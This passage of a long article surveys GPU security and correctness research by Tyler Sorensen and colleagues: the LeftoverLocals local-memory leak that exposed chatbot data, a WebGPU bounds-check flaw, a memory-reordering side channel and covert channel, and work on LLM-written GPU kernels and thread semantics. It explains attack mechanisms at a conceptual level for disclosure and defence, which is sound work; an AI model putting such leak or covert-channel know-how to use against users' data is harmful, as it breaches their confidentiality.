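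WIRED and Forbes reported on LeftoverLocals. The trade press stressed the danger to AI data, in headlines such as SC Media's *AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Imagination GPUs could leak AI secrets via LeftoverLocals* and SecurityWeek's *AI Data Exposed to 'LeftoverLocals' Attack via Vulnerable AMD, Apple, Qualcomm GPUs*. Khlaaf told WIRED that the leak ranged from 5 to 180 megabytes, and that "in the CPU world, even a bit is too much to reveal."

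The official ratings were more moderate. AMD rated the flaw as medium. *CVE-2023-4969*, an advisory from the Linux company Red Hat, gives it 6.5 out of 10, the same score as the US National Vulnerability Database. The flaw scores high for loss of confidentiality, and exploiting it requires no action by the victim. But it does not let an attacker change data or crash the machine, and the attacker must already be able to run programs on it.

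That last condition drew the most common objection. One reader on Slashdot argued that anyone who could put code on a victim's GPU already controlled the system and could steal everything on it. Another replied that an attacker with an ordinary account still could not open other people's files, but could read their data from the GPU. The second reader had the better argument for shared machines. Sorensen and Khlaaf pointed out that programs do not normally need special privileges to use a GPU, and that an attacker could hide the listener in an ordinary app or in a library that other programs use. The objection is stronger for a laptop with one user, because malware running under that user's account can often read their files anyway.

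The risk also depends on how often strangers share a GPU. Sorensen and Khlaaf agreed that big cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft were unlikely to let customers share one in the vulnerable way. Providers either give a customer the whole GPU or use technology that physically divides it, so that each customer has separate local memory. But the researchers would not declare the cloud safe, because providers publish too little about how their systems work. They had seen the leak on multi-user Linux servers, on Windows and Mac desktops, and between Docker containers, which are a common way to keep programs apart on one machine.

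Phones were harder to attack. The researchers could not get a listener to run in the background while the victim used another app. The attack worked only if the two apps were side by side on the screen or the victim switched quickly between them. The researchers also tried a listener on a web page, using WebGPU, but it found only zeros because WebGPU clears local memory before a program can read it.

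A weakness of the chatbot demonstration is that it used a modified version of llama.cpp. The standard routine for the last layer kept partial results of the multiplication in local memory, not the input vector. The researchers replaced it with their own routine, which did store the vector there. They argued that their routine followed normal good practice for GPU programming, and that an attacker could get the same result from the original with more complicated algebra, but they did not demonstrate that attack. They also assumed, without showing it, that identifying the model from its leaked weights would be straightforward. The writer and listener prove the leak without any chatbot, but the demonstration does not establish that an attacker could have read the answers of an unmodified llama.cpp in 2024.

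The basic idea was already known. *CUDA Leaks* (2016), by Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani, had described leaks from several kinds of memory on NVIDIA GPUs, including local memory, and other researchers had recovered parts of web pages from graphics memory in 2014. Sorensen and Khlaaf acknowledged this work and suggested that it might be why NVIDIA's GPUs passed their tests. They argued that their own contribution was to show that the problem affected many more vendors and put machine learning at risk, which the earlier work on NVIDIA had not considered. This seems fair. The other vendors had had years to check their own products for a published flaw, which doesn't reflect well on them.

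The people most at risk were probably those who ran language models on shared servers or workstations with AMD GPUs. The practical danger to most phone owners and cloud customers was small.

### What the authors concluded about AI security

Sorensen and Khlaaf argued more broadly that even an open model runs on GPUs whose workings are mostly closed, and that a flaw there can expose a patient's data however carefully people have checked the model. They were responding to supporters of open models, who often claim that these models are safe because anyone can inspect them. They cited an article in *Nature* which argued that only open-source generative AI could safely transform health care. Open models were also easier targets for this particular attack, because the attacker could download the weights.

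Keeping the weights secret would make it much harder to reconstruct the text, but it would not stop the GPU from leaking data.

They also argued that the industry had no agreed security standard for GPUs. They knew of no common specification for how a GPU should handle sensitive data, and no test suite that would check different vendors' chips for simple leaks. The Vulkan standard did require implementations to preserve any operating system guarantee that one process cannot see another's memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf thought several platforms clearly violated this rule. As with the memory models Sorensen had spent years testing, the rule was of little use until somebody checked whether the chips obeyed it.

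They called for three things:

- a detailed threat model, meaning an account of what sensitive data GPUs process and how an attacker might get at it
- a study of where in the hardware and software to specify and enforce security
- much more testing and auditing, including of the new AI chips that many companies were developing

They already saw some progress, such as AMD's decision to open its ROCm GPU computing software to outside inspection. Neil Trevett, president of the Khronos Group, welcomed their work and said the group was looking into changes to its specifications and conformance tests.

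In a statement that CERT/CC attributed to him, Sorensen warned that the flaw might affect many machine learning systems, in small devices and in data centres, because their main calculations rely heavily on local memory. In his BSidesSF talk he said that a very simple method had exposed a significant leak and that he expected there were many more to find. He has made no known public statement on the wider risks of AI or on how governments should regulate it.

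Other researchers have since shown that an attacker can alter GPU memory as well as read it. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated this on an NVIDIA A6000 with Rowhammer, a technique that accesses some memory cells so rapidly that bits flip in their neighbours. GPUHammer's successor, GPUBreach, used the same technique to take over the whole computer in under 20 seconds, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* (2026). NVIDIA's main recommended defence is error-correcting memory, but *GPUThor* (2026) showed that this is not secure.

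## Browser safety, side channels and AI-written GPU code

WebGPU runs code from any web page a user opens, so mistakes in how GPUs handle memory can become security problems. *SafeRace* (Levine, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which Sorensen co-wrote, investigated whether a page could use WebGPU to read memory outside its own program. The paper came out in October and already listed him at Microsoft.

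### How a safety check can disappear

Developers write WebGPU programs in a language called WGSL. The browser translates WGSL into a lower-level GPU language used by DirectX on Windows, Vulkan on Linux and Android, or Metal on Apple devices. Another compiler, usually the GPU vendor's, turns the result into machine code.

WGSL is designed to be memory-safe, meaning that a program can reach only its own memory. To ensure this, the browser's compiler adds bounds checks, which force every array index into the permitted range.

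Data races undermine these checks. A data race happens when two threads access the same memory location without synchronisation and at least one of them writes to it. WGSL requires a program to stay inside its own memory even if it contains a race, but the lower-level languages leave the behaviour of such a program undefined, as C++ does. The second compiler may therefore optimise the code as if races never happened.

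In the paper's example, an array m has four entries, numbered 0 to 3, and two threads share a number called i[0].

1. Thread 0 writes 2 to i[0].
2. Thread 1 writes 4 to i[0].
3. Thread 0 reads i[0] and uses it as an index into m.

In step 3, the browser's compiler replaces the index with min(i[0], 3), the smaller of the two numbers. Thread 0 therefore reads m[3], which may be the wrong entry but belongs to the program.

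The second compiler analyzes thread 0 on its own. Thread 0 sets i[0] to 2 and never changes it, so the smaller number appears to be 2 and the compiler deletes the check as unnecessary. When the program runs, thread 1 changes i[0] to 4 and thread 0 reads m[4], which is outside the array. That memory could hold data from another tab, because some browsers, including Chrome, run the GPU work of all tabs in one process.

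Both compilers have followed their own rules. The fault is in how the two sets of rules fit together, and Levine and colleagues call this kind of fault a specification vulnerability.

A private variable, which only one thread can access, is not safe either. Suppose thread 0 keeps its index in a private variable x, which also equals 2. To save registers, a compiler could discard x and reload the value from i[0] when the program needs it. Thread 1 can then change thread 0's index by changing i[0].

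To see how realistic this was, the researchers wrote a similar program in C and compiled it with LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler. Ordinary optimisations deleted the check, but the compiled program was still safe because it used the value it had already computed instead of reading the shared location again. Reloading the value from memory would have made it unsafe. As far as the researchers knew, LLVM did not do this, although somebody had proposed it.

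### The remedy and its cost

The researchers propose a remedy in two parts. In the first, the browser's compiler works backwards from each memory access to find every shared value that can affect the index, including values that decide which branch of the program runs. It then makes the accesses to those values atomic. Atomic accesses signal that other threads may change i[0], so the second compiler can no longer treat the value as still 2.

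The second part is a new rule for the lower-level languages, under which a race in one part of a program must not affect parts that have no races. This protects the private variable x. Browsers could instead make every memory access atomic, but that would probably slow many programs too much.

Levine and colleagues built the first part into Chrome's WGSL compiler and tested it on ten WebGPU applications on an Apple M3. About 2% of the kernels needed changes. Eight applications, including all five that ran AI models, showed no slowdown. A sorting kernel ran 9.8% slower and a cryptographic calculation 3% slower. Matrix multiplication usually computes its indices from thread numbers and constants, so it needs no extra protection.

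However, the first part has a gap. WGSL supports atomic access only to 32-bit integers, so the compiler cannot protect an index that depends on a shared floating-point number. WebLLM, a library for running language models in a browser, contains a kernel with such an index, but its developers told the researchers that the kernel was not yet in use.

The team also tested whether an attacker could exploit the vulnerability on existing systems. They wrote a program that generates random WebGPU kernels full of races and out-of-range indices, and ran it for 81 hours on 21 combinations of browser, operating system and GPU vendor. They found no case of a kernel reaching outside its own memory because a compiler had deleted a check. The vulnerability did not appear exploitable on current systems, but the researchers called it a "ticking time bomb" because a compiler update could change that.

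The researchers turned off Chrome's bounds checks on two Apple GPUs to see whether their tests would detect the missing checks. The tests found leaks in 17 of 18 combinations of GPU, memory type and kernel pattern. They can therefore catch a missing check, at least on Apple's chips, but they may not contain the particular code that would make a compiler delete one.

The same campaign suggested that vendors could adopt the second part of the remedy without much trouble. The researchers ran each kernel with and without its racy code and compared the results of the race-free part. The results differed only on one older Intel MacBook, apparently because of an unrelated bug that also appeared in a single-threaded program with no races.

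### Leaks in AMD, Apple and Firefox

The vulnerability matters only if a program reading outside its own memory can reach somebody else's data. The researchers tested whether this was possible on 11 GPUs from six vendors, using Vulkan and Metal directly, without WebGPU's protections. As in the LeftoverLocals tests, one program filled memory with recognisable data and another searched for it.

Some AMD, Arm and Apple GPUs leaked global memory between two programs in the same process. Vendors do not count this as a security flaw, because they only promise to isolate processes from each other. But Chrome's tabs share a process for GPU work, so a deleted check could expose one tab's data to another.

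The tests also found two new leaks between separate processes, and the random kernels exposed a third flaw, in Firefox.

- **AMD:** on two processors with built-in graphics, a program using the open-source Mesa driver could read data that another process had left in global memory. LeftoverLocals had involved local memory.
- **Apple:** on M1 and M2 GPUs, a program could read beyond the end of its own global memory. It could reliably get only one 32-bit value, but two cooperating programs could use this to pass messages slowly.
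- **Firefox:** a pre-release version, on a Windows laptop with a Qualcomm GPU, left out some bounds checks. Mozilla fixed the problem before WebGPU reached the main version of the browser.

AMD recorded the first of these as CVE-2024-36353. In security bulletin SB-6019, *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure*, AMD thanks Levine, Sorensen and Adelin Travers of Trail of Bits for reporting it, and also thanks Fabian Rauscher and Daniel Gruss for reporting the same issue. AMD published the bulletin in February 2025 and rated the flaw 6.5 out of 10, the same score as LeftoverLocals. Linux kernel 6.10 contains a fix, and AMD released new Linux drivers for its Radeon cards in May 2025.

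AMD lists many more affected products than the two processors on which the researchers saw the leak. The list includes the RX 7000 series of desktop cards, although the RX 7900 XT in the study had not leaked global memory. AMD does not believe that the flaw affects products using its ROCm software.

### Spying by counting reorderings

The leaks described so far let an attacker read data directly. *Memory DisOrder*, the January 2026 paper from Sorensen's time at Trail of Bits, describes a side channel, which lets an attacker infer what another program is doing from its effects on the hardware they share.

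Sorensen and his colleagues had long run extra threads to keep memory busy, because this made reorderings more frequent in their litmus tests. Siddens and colleagues realised that another user's program could have the same effect. An attacker can run a litmus test repeatedly and count the reorderings. A change in the count suggests that another program has started, stopped or changed what it is doing.

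The attacker needs only two threads that share memory. Unlike many older side channels, this one doesn't need a precise clock to measure how long a memory access takes. That advantage may be smaller than it sounds, because two threads with shared memory can often build a precise clock. In 2017, researchers had already used reorderings, with the help of a timer, to send about one bit per second on Intel-type processors. The new paper showed that the problem was much more widespread.

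The team detected a signal on all six devices they tested. On four of them, they also built a covert channel, in which two cooperating programs pass messages that the system is supposed to prevent. The sender kept memory very busy for one bit value and less busy for the other, pausing between bits, while the receiver counted reorderings.

| Device | Type | Speed of the covert channel |
|---|---|---|
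| Apple M1 | CPU | 0.66 bits per second |
| Arm A78 | CPU | 0.36 bits per second |
| Intel i7-12700K | CPU | 0.32 bits per second |
| Apple M3 | GPU | 16 bits per second |
| NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4070 | GPU | Not attempted |
| AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT | GPU | Not attempted |

The M3 channel was 95% accurate and takes between six and seven seconds to send a 13-character message. On the Arm and Intel processors, the messages crossed the boundary of a virtual machine, which cloud providers use to keep customers apart.

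The M3 GPU gave a much clearer signal than the other two, probably because it runs kernels from different programs at the same time. NVIDIA and AMD GPUs normally run them one after another. When the researchers switched the NVIDIA card to a mode that runs several at once, early experiments showed much stronger signals. Sharing a GPU more efficiently may therefore make this kind of spying easier.

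The team also used the side channel to work out which of five well-known neural networks a victim was running. They recorded 4,000 counts for each network on each device, using half to learn its pattern and half to test the attack. With samples of 100 counts, they identified the network more than 80% of the time on most devices, and up to 100% on the Intel CPU. The attack reveals much less than LeftoverLocals did, because the attacker has to know in advance that the victim is running one of the five networks and learns nothing about its weights, inputs or outputs.

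A much faster channel may be possible. On the Intel CPU, the researchers could cause reorderings in more than 90% of test runs by pushing one of the test's two variables out of the processor's fastest cache. With 63 tests running together, they reached nearly 30,000 bits per second in a preliminary experiment. But they could not turn it into a full attack, because the signal became unreliable as they tried to separate the sender's memory from the receiver's. They did not understand why.

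That lack of understanding also makes the problem hard to fix. Siddens and colleagues discuss three approaches:

- **Prevent the reorderings.** A system could force untrusted programs to use fences. A fence after every memory access would be very slow, and more selective methods reportedly have an overhead of about 1.5 times on average. It could also accept only programs that are free of data races, such as those written in the safe part of the Rust language.
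- **Disguise the victim's activity.** Programs could add random memory accesses or change how they start threads, but this would be difficult in large applications such as web browsers.
- **Look for the attacker.** This is unlikely to work, since the attack needs only two processor cores and less than 2 MB of memory. On the M3 GPU, it barely slowed the victim.

The researchers sent the paper to Apple, Amazon, AMD, Arm, Google, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Qualcomm and Samsung before publishing it. All ten acknowledged the finding and accepted the publication date. The paper does not report any fixes.

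### Language models that speed up kernels

At Microsoft, Sorensen has also worked on making GPU code faster. An expert usually improves a kernel through a series of small changes, testing it after each one. In *PEAK*, a language model makes these changes by following instructions in plain English. The instructions can be general, such as "unroll a loop", or specific to one calculation.

One of the specific instructions given to the model is to "tile" a loop in matrix multiplication. Without tiling, many threads fetch the same numbers from global memory. In a typical tiled kernel, each workgroup copies small blocks of both matrices into its fast local memory and reuses them.

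PEAK checks that the changed kernel still gives correct results and measures its speed. An engineer can choose the instructions one at a time, or an AI agent can run the whole process. Because each change is small and has a written description, a person can see what it was meant to do and where it went wrong.

The team wrote 16 instructions for matrix multiplication and tried them with NVIDIA's CUDA, AMD's HIP and Microsoft's HLSL. According to *Papers in Markdown*, the resulting kernels matched the vendors' own libraries where these existed. HLSL had no such library, but its kernel matched the speed given in the hardware's documentation. These results are strong, but they may not carry over to less familiar code, because matrix multiplication is one of the most thoroughly studied GPU programs.

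A check that runs a kernel only a few times could also miss a rare reordering, like the one behind the faulty dot product in Sorensen's 2015 talk. He co-authored Kuiper, a system that uses mathematical proof to help programmers write correct GPU code. The PLDI session listing for *SIMT-Step Execution* includes Kuiper alongside his other work.

A newer project, *GPU Goldmines* (Sharma, Levine and colleagues, October 2026), searches for fast settings without a language model. Its tool tries different versions of a WebGPU kernel in the browser and saves their speeds in a shared database. On average, the best settings for one GPU reached only 77% of the possible speed on another. For matrix multiplication, the tuned kernels were 1.41 times as fast as those in llama.cpp's WebGPU version. They were 7 times as fast as those in ONNX Runtime, another program for running AI models, partly because ONNX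 Runtime did not use the GPU's special matrix hardware. With the tuned kernels, llama.cpp ran the first stage of answering, processing the user's prompt, 1.48 times as fast as before.

### Threads that run in step

Fast kernels often rely on subgroups, the groups of typically 16 to 128 threads into which GPU hardware divides each workgroup. Threads in a subgroup (called a warp in CUDA) nominally execute the same instructions together. They can exchange or combine values without going through memory, but GPU programming languages don't fully specify how this works. In *SIMT-Step Execution*, Chen, Rehman and colleagues (2026) set out to define it precisely.

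One difficulty is knowing which threads take part in an operation. Suppose a subgroup has two threads, and each contributes 1 to an addition. Both get 2 if they do this together, but both get 1 if an "if" statement sends them down different branches, each with its own addition. A compiler that merged the identical additions would change the answer from 1 to 2.

It is also unclear how closely the threads stay in step. Suppose each thread writes 0 to its own location and then 1 to the other thread's location. If they run in lockstep, both write 0 before either writes 1, so both locations end up as 1. But if thread 0 finishes before thread 1 starts, thread 1 overwrites the 1 in its own location with 0. Many programmers assume lockstep, but newer specifications increasingly allow threads to run independently.

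SIMT-Step tracks which threads are in the same part of the program at the same time. Its rules determine whether each kind of instruction runs independently, makes the threads wait for each other, or acts as a single operation for the whole group. The researchers defined six versions, from strict lockstep to very loose, so that the groups that write GPU standards could compare them. None of those groups had officially adopted a version when the paper came out in June 2026.

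Chen and colleagues ran about 100,000 test programs on ten GPUs to find out which version fits real hardware. (The paper gives the number of vendors as eight, but its table lists seven.) Most GPUs kept their threads closely in step. But the strictest version was too strict for most of the chips not made by NVIDIA or Apple. On those chips, threads in a subgroup could read different values from the same location while other subgroups were writing to it. Some older programming tricks assume this cannot happen.

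Other departures from lockstep were extremely rare and appeared almost entirely on Qualcomm's chips. On one Qualcomm chip, 14 tests showed these departures with Qualcomm's driver, but none did with the open-source Mesa driver. This suggests a software cause, though the researchers could not confirm it or tell whether the behaviour was deliberate.

SIMT-Step cannot describe CUDA in general, because CUDA does not guarantee that threads will rejoin after taking different branches. *WarpDRF* (Chen, Cogumbreiro and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this by giving programmers a rule. In its most portable form, all threads in a subgroup must carry out each subgroup operation together, and the program must order any conflicting memory accesses. The researchers proved that a program that follows the rule behaves as their simple model predicts, provided that the system it runs on conforms to that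 model. All 16 combinations of device and programming system they tested were consistent with this form of the rule.

They then checked 95 CUDA kernels in llama.cpp, the program from the LeftoverLocals demonstration. Of these, 77 followed the rule and 18 had confirmed or possible problems. Three contained previously unknown data races. In one kernel, some threads write to local memory, the subgroup exchanges values, and the threads then read the memory. The exchange doesn't guarantee that the earlier writes are visible, so a thread may read old data. The textbook lock that Sorensen helped expose in 2015 had much the same fault.

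In 2026, Sorensen and his colleagues presented Parallel X, a game that teaches parallel programming to university students. It emphasizes debugging, which they think becomes more important as AI writes more code. Sorensen is also experimenting with AI agents on his home page. They pick a daily fact from his papers and are meant to suggest a daily research idea, but in May 2026 the space for the idea still held a placeholder.
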